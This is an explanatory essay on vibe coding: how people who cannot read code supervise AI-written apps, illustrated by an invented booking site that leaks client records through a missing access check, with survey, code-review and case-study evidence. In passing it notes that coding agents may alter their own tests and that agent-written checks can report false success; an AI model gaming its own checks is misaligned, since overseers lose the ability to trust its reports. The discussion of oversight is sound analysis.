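# Vibe coding and the supervision of AI-written software by people who cannot evaluate it

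## What vibe coding is and what its users can check

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to an AI model in ordinary language and accepting the code without reading it. The user states what the program should do, tries the result, asks for changes and tries again. The model is a large language model (LLM), which generates text and code. In most current tools it works as a coding agent, planning the job, writing the code, running it and revising it over many steps with little human input. People with no programming skill can therefore produce working websites and apps, and many publish them.

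An invented case can help show how far users who have never programmed can check the software they accept. A massage therapist who has never written a program wants her clients to book appointments online. She opens an app-building service and types that she needs a site where clients can log in, pick a free hour and leave notes about their injuries. The service produces one, and the login page works. But she doesn't know that the server (the computer that stores the data and answers requests from clients' browsers) will send any client's record to anyone who asks for it.

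### The name and its drift

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI work at Tesla, coined the phrase "vibe coding" in a February 2025 post on X, which Martin Fowler (2026) reprints in *Vibe Coding*. Karpathy described a way of programming in which he would "forget that the code even exists". He dictated requests instead of typing them, accepted every edit without looking at it, and pasted error messages back to the model without comment. When the model could not fix a bug, he worked around it or asked for random changes until it went away. He admitted that the code grew beyond his usual comprehension, and he called the method "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Karpathy was an expert who chose not to read the code, and hardly anyone would depend on the software he had in mind.

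People soon began using the phrase without either condition. Within seven weeks, the programmer Simon Willison worried that the definition was "already escaping its original intent" (quoted in Tsai, 2025). He called this semantic diffusion, Fowler's name for what happens when people pick up a popular term from one another without going back to what its author meant. Karpathy replied that definitions would take some time to settle.

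Writers have not settled on a definition of vibe coding. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security research, deliberately uses the term broadly, for any development where natural language is the main interface and AI does a growing share of the work, however much a human reviews. Fowler defends a narrower sense. He observes that many programmers now have LLMs write all their code but still review it and care about its structure. He calls this "agentic programming" and considers it a different activity with different consequences. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei and colleagues, 2025) also stays close to the narrow sense, in which vibe coders judge code by watching what it does, without understanding it line by line.

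In a February 2026 retrospective, reprinted in gu-log's *Vibe Coding Turns One* (2026), Karpathy explained that models had been weak enough a year earlier that people mostly used vibe coding for fun throwaway projects and demos. He proposed the name "agentic engineering" for the professional version. Some companies that grew up with the older label have also moved away from it. Anton Osika, chief executive of the Swedish app-building service Lovable, declared in September 2026 that AI-built apps were "way past vibes" (Constantin, 2026, *“We’re way past vibes,” says Lovable’s Anton Osika*). His statement does not show whether Lovable's customers read the code.

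Because some sources use "vibe coding" in the broad sense, a statistic about it may describe professional code that a professional reviewed. We can learn little about the therapist from such a figure. Below, the term has its narrow meaning except where a source uses the broad one.

### What the agent does and what the user approves

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, which developers call the harness, gives it tools, instructions and checks. Jha and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the harness adds relevant material, such as existing files and earlier error reports, to the user's request. The model uses this to draft a plan and some code. When the model requests an action, such as running a command, installing a package or querying a database, the harness carries it out. The harness then builds the program, runs whatever tests exist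 and returns any failures to the model, which tries again. Some harnesses also include an AI reviewer, a model instance that inspects code written by another instance or another model.

This loop corrects a fault only when there is a sign of failure, such as an error message. In early 2025 Karpathy pasted in error messages by hand, and current agents collect these signs automatically. The fault in the booking app produces no such sign, so the loop doesn't correct it. The program builds, the pages load, and every test passes unless someone has written one for this exact point.

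How much the human still approves depends on how people use the agent. Jha and colleagues distinguish six levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What the human approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion |
| 1 | Writes fragments of code on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| 2 | Proposes edits across many files | Each set of changes |
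| 3 | Runs commands, tests and outside tools | Individual commands or risky steps |
| 4 | Plans, builds, tests and submits work unattended | The finished outcome, such as a deployed app |
| 5 | Starts maintenance and improvements on its own | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions |

They identify two steps on this ladder where security changes. From level 3, the agent acts instead of only proposing, so a flaw can affect the machine it runs on. From level 4, nobody approves the separate steps, and a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has looked. The therapist is at level 4 because the service shows her an app and she decides whether to publish it. But the levels measure formal authority, which a person can hold without exercising. Karpathy's tool offered him each set of changes for approval, as at level 2, but he habitually accepted everything, so his approval was only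 a formality.

### What the therapist can see and what she cannot

Suppose the therapist tests the site carefully. She tries to log in with a wrong password, and the site rejects it. She books an hour, and the calendar no longer shows it as available. She sets up two test clients and logs in as each, and each account shows only its own appointments. All of this visible behaviour, meaning what a user can observe by running the software, is correct.

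Now suppose a real client, Ben, logs in. His browser asks the server for record 42, which is his, and the server sends it. The number is part of the request, and Ben can change it. If he asks for record 43 he receives another client's name, telephone number and injury notes. He does not even need to log in first, because the server never compares the person asking with the record. A short script could request every number in turn and copy the whole client list. In simplified form, the server's instructions ought to read:

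```
record = find_record(requested_number)
if requester not in (record.client, record.therapist): return "refused"
return record
```

The agent wrote the first and third lines but left out the second, and without it the list of clients is public. The login page can work properly without fixing this, because it establishes who a user is, while the missing line determines what that user may see.

A hidden property of an app is one that matters but does not show in normal use, such as who else can read the records. The missing line is a silent defect, a fault that produces no error message, failed test or other visible sign. It is also a vulnerability, a defect that an attacker can exploit. This type of vulnerability is called broken access control, which means the software fails to check whether a user may see or change something. A silent defect is not always a vulnerability. If the app added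 up a client's unpaid fees wrongly, an attacker could not use the mistake to break in, but the therapist might lose money for months before she noticed.

Her test with two pretend clients seems to check for this fault but passes anyway, because the app's pages only request the record of whoever has logged in. Ordinary clicking therefore never produces the request that would expose the fault. She needed to log in as one client and request the other's record directly. She could do that without reading any code, but she would first have to know that such a request is possible and that servers do not refuse it by default.

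Ge and colleagues offer a notation that helps here. They describe the human in vibe coding by two abilities. One turns the needs of the job into instructions. The other is the ability to judge, which they write as

$$H_{eval}: O \to \{0,1\} \times F$$

The function takes an output from the set $O$ and returns a verdict (0 for reject, 1 for accept) and some feedback from the set $F$. The output includes the code for a programmer who reads it, but only what appears on the screen for the therapist. Adding the missing line to the booking app would not change what she sees in ordinary use, so her verdict would have to be the same for both versions. To tell them apart, she needs a new kind of observation, or someone else's, rather than a more careful look at the same screens.

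A clean result today would not guarantee that later versions are sound either. Fowler points out that LLMs do not give the same output every time, and that a request for an improvement can introduce errors in parts of the program that should not have changed. Even if the first version of the booking app had contained the check, a request for a different calendar next month could remove it, and the therapist would see only that the calendar had changed.

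### Four people who might approve the same app

The therapist is one of several people who could be in charge of this app. They differ in whether they can read code and in what they do before they accept it.

A programmer who reads the code has the best chance of finding the fault, because it is visible there, though readers do miss things. She opens the part of the program that handles client records, sees that nothing checks whether the requester is allowed to view the record, and adds a line to check.

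Karpathy's original vibe coder is a programmer who could read the code but does not. He gets roughly the same information as the therapist, but he knows that servers need access checks, so he may ask for one in his first request, and he can read the code when something goes wrong.

The careful therapist above is an example of someone who cannot read the code but tests the product. She will catch a broken button or a double booking, and with a good list of things to try, she might catch more.

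If someone who cannot read the code publishes the software without testing it, because they like the look of the front page, their approval adds almost nothing to any checks the service runs automatically.

The last two are non-expert overseers, people who decide whether to accept AI-written software but lack the skill to judge its code. What follows is mainly about them. The programmer who does not read the code still matters, because comparing him with the therapist helps to separate two explanations of failure: not reading the code and not knowing how to program. If his software leaks as often as hers, the cause may be that neither of them reads the code, and teaching her to program would achieve little unless she then read it. If his leaks less often, his background knowledge helps even when he doesn't read the code.

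Researchers have often studied programmers. Sarkar and Drosos (2025) present *Vibe coding* as the first empirical study of the practice. In March and April 2025, they searched YouTube and Twitch for recordings of people who said they were vibe coding. They found 35 videos and analysed five in detail, about eight and a half hours in all, in which programmers talked through their work. They had planned to compare programmers with non-programmers but dropped the question because none of the sessions they found was by a person without programming expertise. The programmers they watched alternated between prompting, scanning the code quickly, trying out the app and editing by hand. Sarkar and Drosos conclude that vibe coding still requires expertise, but for different tasks, such as judging code at a glance and deciding when to take over from the AI.

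Five videos cannot show what is typical, and people who broadcast their work may behave differently from people who do not. Still, the programmers in the study called their work vibe coding and looked at the code anyway, which suggests that the distinction between programmers who read the code and those who do not is unclear in practice. The therapist could not check her software this way, because a quick scan of the code would tell her nothing.

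Her situation is a small, everyday example of what AI researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate unaided. Ge and colleagues list it among the open challenges for coding agents. The comparison is limited because the research problem also includes work that no human could evaluate, whereas any competent programmer could find the missing line in the booking app. But this difference also makes vibe coding easier to study, since an expert can afterwards count the mistakes the non-expert accepted. Researchers deliberately set up a similar arrangement in sandwiching experiments.

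### How many people build this way

Nobody has published a census of vibe coders, and the available numbers come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in them. The most detailed are from Lovable, which announced in August 2026 that people had created more than 60 million projects on its service since its launch in November 2024. Apps built there received over 900 million visits a month, up from 720 million two months earlier, according to the company. Exame's *Lovable cresce com onda do ‘vibe coding’ e atinge US$ 400 milhões* (2026) gives the company's own count of more than 8 million users as of March.

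The daily rate is less certain. Lovable put it at 100,000 new projects a day in a post marking its first year. *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*, an undated customer story by Anthropic, whose models Lovable uses, gives more than 200,000. The Next Web reported more than 50 million projects in June 2026, and the rise to more than 60 million by mid-August works out at roughly 150,000 a day. That is the same order of magnitude as both figures, but the totals are too rounded for a closer check. Not every project is an app in use, either. Lovable offers business customers a feature for cleaning up abandoned apps, so presumably there are many.

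The share of non-programmers is even harder to determine. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026), which draws on product usage from January 2025 to May 2026 and a user survey from May 2026, reports that 80% of its builders are in "self-identified non-technical roles". The Next Web reported this as 80% who "self-identify as non-technical", but a founder or designer may read code well, and the figure does not show how many do. It is also one company's description of its own customers and should not be generalized to all vibe coders. Replit, a similar service, has 50 million users according to Bowden (2026), in *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation*, but they include engineers as well as students and teachers, so that total is even less useful for estimating how many cannot program.

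Lovable's June report mentions customer databases, inventory systems, personnel platforms and online shops among the things people build. According to the company's August account of its survey, nearly 8 in 10 users are working on a business or side project they hope to earn money from, and more than a third of those already do. Fowler advises keeping vibe coding for disposable software used only by its author or by a close group of collaborators who understand and accept the risks. A customer database holds information about people who cannot accept these risks, because they do not know how the software was written.

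## The case that supervision is already failing

Some programmers believe that nobody effectively supervises much of this software, whether it is made at companies or by people who cannot code. Mario Zechner and Armin Ronacher, who built the harness inside the popular AI agent OpenClaw, think AI tools are producing a huge amount of bad and possibly dangerous code. In *The AI Superstars Who Say a ‘Vibe Slop’ Crisis Is Coming*, Mims (2026) quotes Zechner's prediction that "eventually it will catch up to us". Both men use AI for drudge work, and their complaint is mostly about companies that employ engineers.

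Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, is harsher about non-programmers. In *Vibe coding toward the incident horizon* (2026), he writes that they can build serious applications only in the sense that non-pilots can land a plane if crashing counts as landing. He says the app usually works when its maker shows it off because "the demo is the model’s natural habitat", where users behave correctly and the network never fails.

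These are the opinions of experienced people, not backed by defect counts. Their reasoning is stronger than their rhetoric because it could hold even if models keep improving. On this view, users correct only the faults they can see, the people who could see more have too much code to read, and whoever accepts the code often doesn't suffer the consequences of the remaining faults.

### Users correct what they can see

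A vibe coder improves software by asking for fixes to the faults she notices. A therapist who builds a calendar this way will ask for a fix if it shows the wrong month, but she never asks for the missing access check because she cannot see that it is missing. A few rounds of this remove most of the visible faults and leave nearly all the others in place.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose the first version of an app contains 100 defects, 60 visible in ordinary use and 40 hidden. The user catches 90% of the visible defects and 5% of the hidden ones. A better model then writes the same app with only 6 visible and 20 hidden defects, and she catches the same percentage of each kind as before.

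| Illustrative figures, not measurements | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible defects written | 60 | 6 |
| Hidden defects written | 40 | 20 |
| Visible defects she catches | 54 | 5.4 |
| Hidden defects she catches | 2 | 1 |
| Visible defects she publishes | 6 | 0.6 |
| Hidden defects she publishes | 38 | 19 |
| All defects she publishes | 44 | 19.6 |

With the earlier model, 38 of the 44 defects she publishes are hidden. With the better one, the visible failures she meets fall tenfold, but the defects she publishes fall by only a little more than half. If she judges the model by how often it fails in front of her, she will overestimate how much her published software has improved. She also catches a smaller share of the defects, down from 56 of the earlier model's 100 to about a quarter of the better model's 26. She may reasonably feel that testing is hardly worth the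 trouble, although she is still publishing 19 hidden defects.

Testing the screens harder would barely help. If the model writes $v$ visible and $h$ hidden defects, and she catches shares $a$ and $b$ of them, the number she publishes is

$$D = (1-a)v + (1-b)h$$

Perfect attention to the screen makes $a$ equal to 1 and removes the first term, which reduces her defects from 19.6 to 19. To reduce the second term, she needs a way to catch hidden defects or a model that writes fewer of them.

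The gloomy result depends on assuming that hidden defects decline more slowly than visible ones. If the better model had cut both kinds tenfold, she would publish 4.4 defects and her good impression would be accurate. But there are reasons to expect a gap. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, an account of their own experience with these tools, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) observed that the tools built what users asked for but often left out security and reliability until somebody specified them. A user who has never programmed may not know to specify them. Automatic tests may not close the gap, because tests written by the same AI that wrote the code are not independent evidence, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. These observations don't measure how fast hidden defects are falling.

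Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not solve the problem. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. The three groups had broadly similar opinions of the code's quality, and all recognized its limitations, but they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, while the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Fawzy and colleagues call this a "perception-action gap". The therapist may therefore already suspect that AI code can be insecure, and a warning would not help her find the missing line. However, the survey relies on self-reports, and a professional who claims to always check may only glance at the code.

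Someone who cannot read code may be unable to fix even a fault they can see. Waseem and colleagues describe building a tool for analysing programs. At first they felt they had done weeks of work in minutes, but then the results stopped displaying correctly. Each time they asked the AI to fix this, it added hundreds of lines and the fault remained. They finally read the code themselves and found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program. The therapist could only have kept asking the AI to fix it. The programmer Steve Krouse compares this to "paying off credit card debt with another credit card" in *Vibe code is legacy code*.

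### People who can read code are reading less of it

A programmer who read the therapist's code would presumably catch far more than 5% of its hidden defects. At software companies, a fellow programmer usually inspects each proposed set of changes, called a pull request, before it merges into the main program. Critics argue that AI now produces more pull requests than programmers can inspect.

The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which uses the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure, and the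 company labelled about 90% of all pull requests as AI-authored. Because the company had also grown, total volume had more than tripled. The number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

Human reviewers did not keep up. The share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled most of the extra load by approving changes without comment. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that an AI reviewer inspected rose from about 19% to 84%.

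No obvious damage followed. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before.

The revert figures may be reassuring. If human reviewers had been stopping many bad changes, engineers should have reverted more changes once there was less human review. They did not, so perhaps much of the lost review had achieved little, or the AI reviewers did the job equally well. The researchers also found that in the two weeks after an AI-authored change merged, its author opened more bug fixes than usual. But new features rose by nearly the same margin, so authors seem to have been doing more work in general rather than just repairing bad code.

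But engineers revert a change only after someone notices a defect in it. They will quickly undo a change that breaks the payment page, but one that exposes customers' records will stay in place until someone looks for the problem, and fewer people were looking. In the calculation above, reverts would mostly track the visible defects. The total number of reverts can also grow while their share stays stable, and reverts per developer did increase, though more slowly than pull requests as a whole. He and his colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality but say they "cannot rule out quality costs". Their data are fairly good evidence that the software did not start crashing more, but weak evidence about its access checks.

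Other companies may not have had even this much stability. Harvey, who studies software delivery in Google's DORA research programme, told Scientific American that heavier use of AI goes with more rollbacks of changes already in production. The company that He and colleagues studied was also unusually well suited to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in public code from AI developers, humans typically reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI were closed without explicit review.

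Reviewers who open AI-written changes seem to review them carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which humans went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human code. At the company with the doubling target, AI-authored pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and were no less likely to get a human reviewer. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval from AI-authored changes when they remained unsure. Volume is therefore a better explanation than misplaced trust for the drop in review at that company. The earlier standard was not high either; *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) notes that even human-written pull requests often get little substantive feedback.

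Trust does seem to matter for some people who work alone. Simon Willison's golden rule for production software, quoted in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, was that he would not commit any code he could not explain to somebody else. By May 2026 he had relaxed it. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, he says of coding agents, "I’m not reviewing every line of code that they write anymore", and he includes software for production use. He is confident that an agent will correctly write a simple piece of server code that runs a database query and returns the results.

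Willison compares this to working in a large organization, where he would use another team's image-resizing service and read its code only if something went wrong. The comparison makes him uneasy because a coding agent, unlike a team, has no reputation to protect. He also sees a danger of "normalization of deviance", in which people get used to skipping a precaution because nothing bad has happened yet.

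Willison's example is close to the therapist's problem. Her server also runs a query and returns the result, but without the access check, which nobody requested. Willison has 25 years of experience and would probably think to request it, so he takes a smaller risk than she does. But like her, he waits for trouble to appear, and this misses the same defects. He now prefers to know that someone has used the software every day for two weeks, because AI can produce a tidy project with thorough tests in half an hour. That test has the same weakness. Two weeks of bookings would expose most of the visible faults in the therapist's app, but Ben could still read another client's notes.

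Other engineers describe a similar growth in trust. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. One compared his use of the company's coding agent to Google Maps, which he had first used only for unfamiliar routes and now used on his daily commute. The company describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise the AI but may lose them by relying on it. A security engineer recalled an AI proposal that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which a less experienced person would not have recognized as a problem. If these skills fade, today's experts will gradually become non-expert overseers. The interviews show that some engineers worry about this, but they cannot show how much skill anyone has lost.

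### Accepting is quick, and the harm may fall on others

Someone with the skill and time to check code still needs a reason to do it. Thomas (2026), in *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding*, an essay on the website of the AI company fast.ai, argues that vibe coding discourages checking. She compares it to playing a modern slot machine. A player who bets 20 cents and gets 15 back has lost 5 cents, but the machine signals a win. Gambling researchers call this a loss disguised as a win. They call the absorbed state that such machines can produce "dark flow". It resembles the healthy concentration of skilled work but lacks accurate feedback about how well the person is doing.

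Thomas thinks the agent's visible activity and the amount of code it produces serve as the celebration. Users may not find out for weeks or months whether the code is any good. The agent also offers them choices as it works, which can make them feel more in control than they are. Her main example is Ronacher, who spent two months building tools with AI and felt great about many of them, but later realized that he did not use them or that they did not work as he had thought.

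Little of this is evidence about vibe coding. The slot-machine research is about gamblers, and Ronacher is one person. The only measurement of programmers in the essay comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities. Developers in its study estimated that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They were experienced programmers using the tools of early 2025, and the study compared their actual and estimated speed, so it is not evidence of whether non-programmers misjudge the quality of software. Thomas's hypothesis is plausible, and researchers could test it, for instance by varying how much progress an agent displays and counting how often users check its work.

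Some users may know that their code is flawed. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of practitioners' online writing (not the paper of the same title by Waseem and colleagues), reports that vibe coders knowingly accept flawed code because they want to move fast, though it also describes an "instant success" that gives people false confidence.

Economic incentives alone can lead the therapist to make the wrong decision for her clients, even if she is neither careless nor deluded. Willison considers it grossly irresponsible to vibe code software for other people, because "Other people get hurt by your stupid bugs". Suppose, again with invented figures, that a security review would cost the therapist \$500 and would certainly find the missing check. Without the review, there is a 5% chance that her records leak, which would cost her \$2,000 in lost business and her clients a total of \$40,000.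 The review saves her an expected \$100, so she is better off skipping it. Counting her clients' losses as well, it saves an expected \$2,100, far more than the \$500 it costs.

Her clients cannot see the missing check either, so they cannot choose a therapist with safer software, and if their notes leak they may never learn where the leak came from. The law could put more of the loss on her or on the app-building service, but that would change her calculation only if she knew the risk existed.

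Companies can create a similar incentive for their own staff. The firm with the doubling target measured success by merged pull requests, which increase when engineers work faster and don't decrease when they review less. The people who stand to gain most from accepting code may also be the least able to judge it. Wang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which less experienced developers reported both the highest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing what agents produced.

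### Most unread code may not need a reader

Defenders of vibe coding can accept much of this and still deny that supervision is failing. Checking code takes time, and a lot of software does not justify it. It is sensible, for example, to have an agent write a quiz for a friend's birthday and never look at the code. Willison is happy for people to vibe code a personal tool if its bugs would hurt only them. Krouse thinks the method is perfect for prototypes and throwaway projects, and Waseem and colleagues recommend it for internal tools, mock-ups and early experiments.

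Some evidence suggests that people ration their attention in this way. The engineers at Anthropic tended to hand over work that was unimportant or easy to check, and more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, found that its sources reported prototyping more often than production use. A low rate of review across all AI-written software could then be what we should expect from careful people.

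But people can ration their attention well only if they know which of their projects are risky. An experienced engineer usually knows. The therapist might consider her site unimportant because she has only forty clients, without realizing that their injury notes make it sensitive. The risk can also grow without anyone deciding to accept it, as when a prototype gets its first real customers. *Vibe Coding in Practice* advises people never to move a prototype into production without adding tests and code review. It is unclear whether people follow such advice, and *Vibe Coding in Software Development* did not systematically collect evidence on when a prototype is ready for production.

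To answer this reply, critics have to show that software holding other people's data or money often has serious hidden defects, which studies such as an audit of 200 apps can test, and that the people building it fail to notice them, which experiments can test. They also have to show that builders do not check more carefully when the stakes are higher. Showing that a lot of code goes unread is not enough. Most users in Lovable's survey hoped to earn money from what they were building, but the survey does not cover what they check before customers start using it.

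## The case that people can supervise software they cannot read

Some practitioners think a person can stay in control of software by stating clearly what it should do, judging whether it does it, limiting what the agent can reach, and personally approving the few steps that are hard to undo. They reject the critics' assumption that people control software mainly by reading its code or having somebody else read it. Willison, though uneasy about code he no longer reads, wrote in August 2026 that checking every line by eye "has never been the most effective way to validate a change".

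If they are right, the therapist does not have to learn to program. But she still needs evidence about the properties of the software that she cannot see, and she has to know what that evidence proves.

### Clients, managers and compilers

In *Vibe coding in prod*, a 2025 talk, Erik Schluntz, who researches coding agents at Anthropic, compares vibe coding to management. A chief technology officer who does not understand a specialist's methods can still write acceptance tests, which state what the finished work must do. A product manager can try out a feature without reading its code, and a chief executive can spot-check the figures he understands in an accountant's work. Schluntz advises people to "forget that the code exists, but not that the product exists", and to find a layer of the work that they can verify without knowing what lies underneath.

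Schluntz's main example is a 22,000-line change to the software Anthropic uses for reinforcement learning, a way of training models by rewarding good results. People spent days working out the requirements and guiding the agent. Most of the change was in parts that nothing else depended on, and engineers read the parts that later work would build on. To check the rest, they ran long stress tests and designed the system so that a person could easily verify its inputs and outputs. He says the team became as confident in this change as in any other.

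This is one success, described by a company that sells coding agents, and the conditions were favourable. The engineers knew which parts to read, and the system ran offline, so Schluntz was confident it posed no security problem. He warns that fully non-technical people should not build a business from scratch this way, because they cannot ask the right questions. His argument therefore applies better to the programmer who chooses not to read the code than to the therapist.

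The therapist already relies on work she cannot inspect. If she hires an electrician to rewire her treatment room, she checks that the lights come on and leaves the rest to him. This is reasonable because her check is not the only safeguard. The electrician could lose his licence or reputation, she can sue him, and an inspector may look at the wiring. He will also ground the sockets without being asked. A coding agent faces no comparable penalties, and it may leave out an access check that nobody requested. The app-building service could take on some of the electrician's duties, such as accepting liability for data leaks, but then the therapist would be relying on the company rather than on her own supervision. The commentator Matthew Yglesias decided after five months that he would rather buy software from professionally managed companies that use AI than vibe code his own. Willison broadly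 agrees, and would rather hire a plumber than learn plumbing from YouTube videos.

Still, the comparison with managers is useful to the therapist. "No client can see another client's notes" is a good acceptance test that she would understand at once. She lacks only a reason to think of it and a way to try it beyond clicking through the screens, and both seem easier to provide than a programming education.

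Schluntz also compares coding agents to compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. He supposes that early programmers read a compiler's output because they did not trust it, and hardly any do so now. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes the methods that replaced this reading. After FORTRAN automated much of the work of writing machine code in 1957, researchers proved a simple compiler correct (1967), wrote standard tests for FORTRAN compilers (1973), found ways to check each translation separately (1998), formally verified a realistic compiler (2009) and tested compilers on randomly generated programs (2011).

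Ferris and Bonilla consider the analogy limited. Coding agents have to guess what an incomplete request means, they act on systems that change as they work, and they may alter their own tests. A programmer who trusts a compiler also still has the source code, which specifies exactly what the program should do, so the compiler's translation is either correct or not. The therapist's request for a booking site did not specify who may read record 43. Compilers also improve because many people use the same one, so fixing a fault that one person reports helps them all. The therapist's app has forty clients, and nobody else runs the same code.

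### A healthcare platform whose operator could not read its code

Ferris and Bonilla mainly study a real case much like the therapist's. An operator with no formal training in software engineering used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform, which she could not have built alone, supported note-taking, scheduling and payroll, as well as background functions such as access control, backups and audits. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice, in June and August 2026, and compared her account where they could with six months of project records, including decision logs, incident records and lists of checks.

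She did not design her workflow in advance. It grew by trial and error as failures exposed weaknesses, and it eventually had these steps:

1. At the start of each session, the building agent rereads a rulebook for the project, the current lists of tasks and problems, and instructions for recurring jobs. Each session starts afresh, so the agent learns earlier lessons only from these files.
2. The operator describes a feature. She approves or changes the proposed approach before the agent writes any code.
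3. The finished change has to pass the project's tests.
4. A separate agent reviews the change. It works in a fresh context, which means it has not seen the conversation that produced the code.
5. The change goes to staging, a private copy of the platform where the operator can try it herself.
6. She decides whether to release it. Nothing reaches the live platform without her explicit approval.

The agents worked with test data throughout. The system's design and file permissions blocked them from production data (the practice's real records).

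The operator also commissioned wider audits from new agents that had taken no part in development. For difficult decisions, she could ask models from several companies the same question without showing them one another's replies. When she confirmed a fault, she had the agent fix it, look for similar faults elsewhere and, where appropriate, add a test to catch it if it came back. Agents could propose lessons to keep for later sessions, but she decided which to store. Ferris and Bonilla call this arrangement "asymmetric delegation". She handed over the coding and much of the technical review but kept control over lasting rules and releases.

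Some of these precautions protect against the agent more than against its code. Keeping the agent away from real records prevents it from copying or deleting them while it works. It would not have protected the therapist's clients from Ben, because her live app needs the real records and sends them out itself.

The operator's approach to tests is more relevant to hidden properties. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she said. To find out whether a test could detect a fault, she had the fault deliberately recreated and confirmed that the test failed. The therapist could do the same with a test that logs in as one client and requests another client's record. She could tell the agent to remove the access check from a private copy of the app and run the test on that copy. She would still depend on the agent to remove the right line, but if the test passed anyway, she would know not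 to rely on it.

Ferris and Bonilla then asked whether the accumulated checks covered the dangers that worry security experts. They compared the checks with four outside references that had not been used to create them: two lists of common risks from OWASP, a software security nonprofit; a list of 25 dangerous weaknesses from the MITRE Corporation; and the relevant parts of US health-privacy rules. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%.

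This is a good result for someone without training, though much of it may be due to the models. The references are public, and Ferris and Bonilla caution that the models may have learned from them. The source of the knowledge would hardly matter for the therapist's purposes. A more serious limitation is that an item counts as covered if a check addresses it, even if the check does not work, and several checks on this platform did not work.

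### Checks that gave false reassurance

Several backup monitors confirmed that intermediate steps had taken place but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without producing an error. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. Suppose 50 checks should run, 10 never start, and 39 of the remaining 40 pass. The report would show 97.5%, although only 78% of the 50 checks had passed. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly flagged legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly attempted an automated repair, which disrupted operations.

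Most of these were silent defects in the checks themselves. The operator could see that a monitor reported success but not what it had checked, much as the therapist can see that her login page works. Staging worked for visible behaviour, but the clearest failures involved things the operator could not observe directly, such as backups and whether an audit had run in full. The critics would have predicted this pattern. Each extra monitor or reviewing agent also gave her another result to interpret.

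Ferris and Bonilla draw four concerns from these incidents, and each gives a question to ask of any check. The booking app examples are invented.

| Question | How a check on the booking app could fail |
|---|---|
| Does it observe the intended outcome, or something easier to measure? | A test confirms that the site rejects a wrong password but never requests another client's record |
| Is there evidence that it ran? | A weekly security scan stopped a month ago, and the therapist still sees the last green tick |
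| Do missing or empty results stay visible? | A scan that could not open the client database reports that it found no problems |
| Is its authority limited, so that a mistake cannot immediately do harm? | A monitor mistakes a busy Monday for an attack and locks every client out |

People can ask these questions without reading code, and the therapist could answer some of them herself. She could look up the date of the last scan, or restore a backup to a private copy of the app and check whether yesterday's bookings are there. But to judge whether an access test checks for the right outcome, she has to know that people can send requests directly to the server.

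One case cannot show that this way of working is safe. The operator helped create both the platform and the process for governing it, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that this may have made the interpretation too favourable. They concentrated on specific failures and checked the interviews against the records, but the records can only contain failures that somebody noticed. They had no similar project without the workflow for comparison, and they do not claim that the platform had fewer defects, was secure or complied with the law. The reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the building agent, so they may have missed the same errors. The case does show that someone without training can keep control of the important decisions for months and discover that some of her checks are wrong. It is unclear how many people would put in this much effort.

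### Breaking a request into small decisions

The healthcare operator learned what to ask for partly from things going wrong, which is risky with patients' records. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) instead have a model question the user before an agent builds anything. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper as *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*.

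The method starts with a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing website. A model divides the project into a tree with five branches: an overview, core functions, general requirements such as speed and security, business rules, and user experience. Each branch splits into smaller topics. For each topic, the model asks the user to choose between a few options or rank them, though she can answer that she does not care or does not know. The model then summarizes her preferences and revises the rest of the tree to fit them. After the last topic, it writes a requirements document, which describes what the software should do and can serve as instructions for a coding agent.

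One question for the therapist might be who should be able to read a client's notes. She could answer it easily, although she might never have raised it herself.

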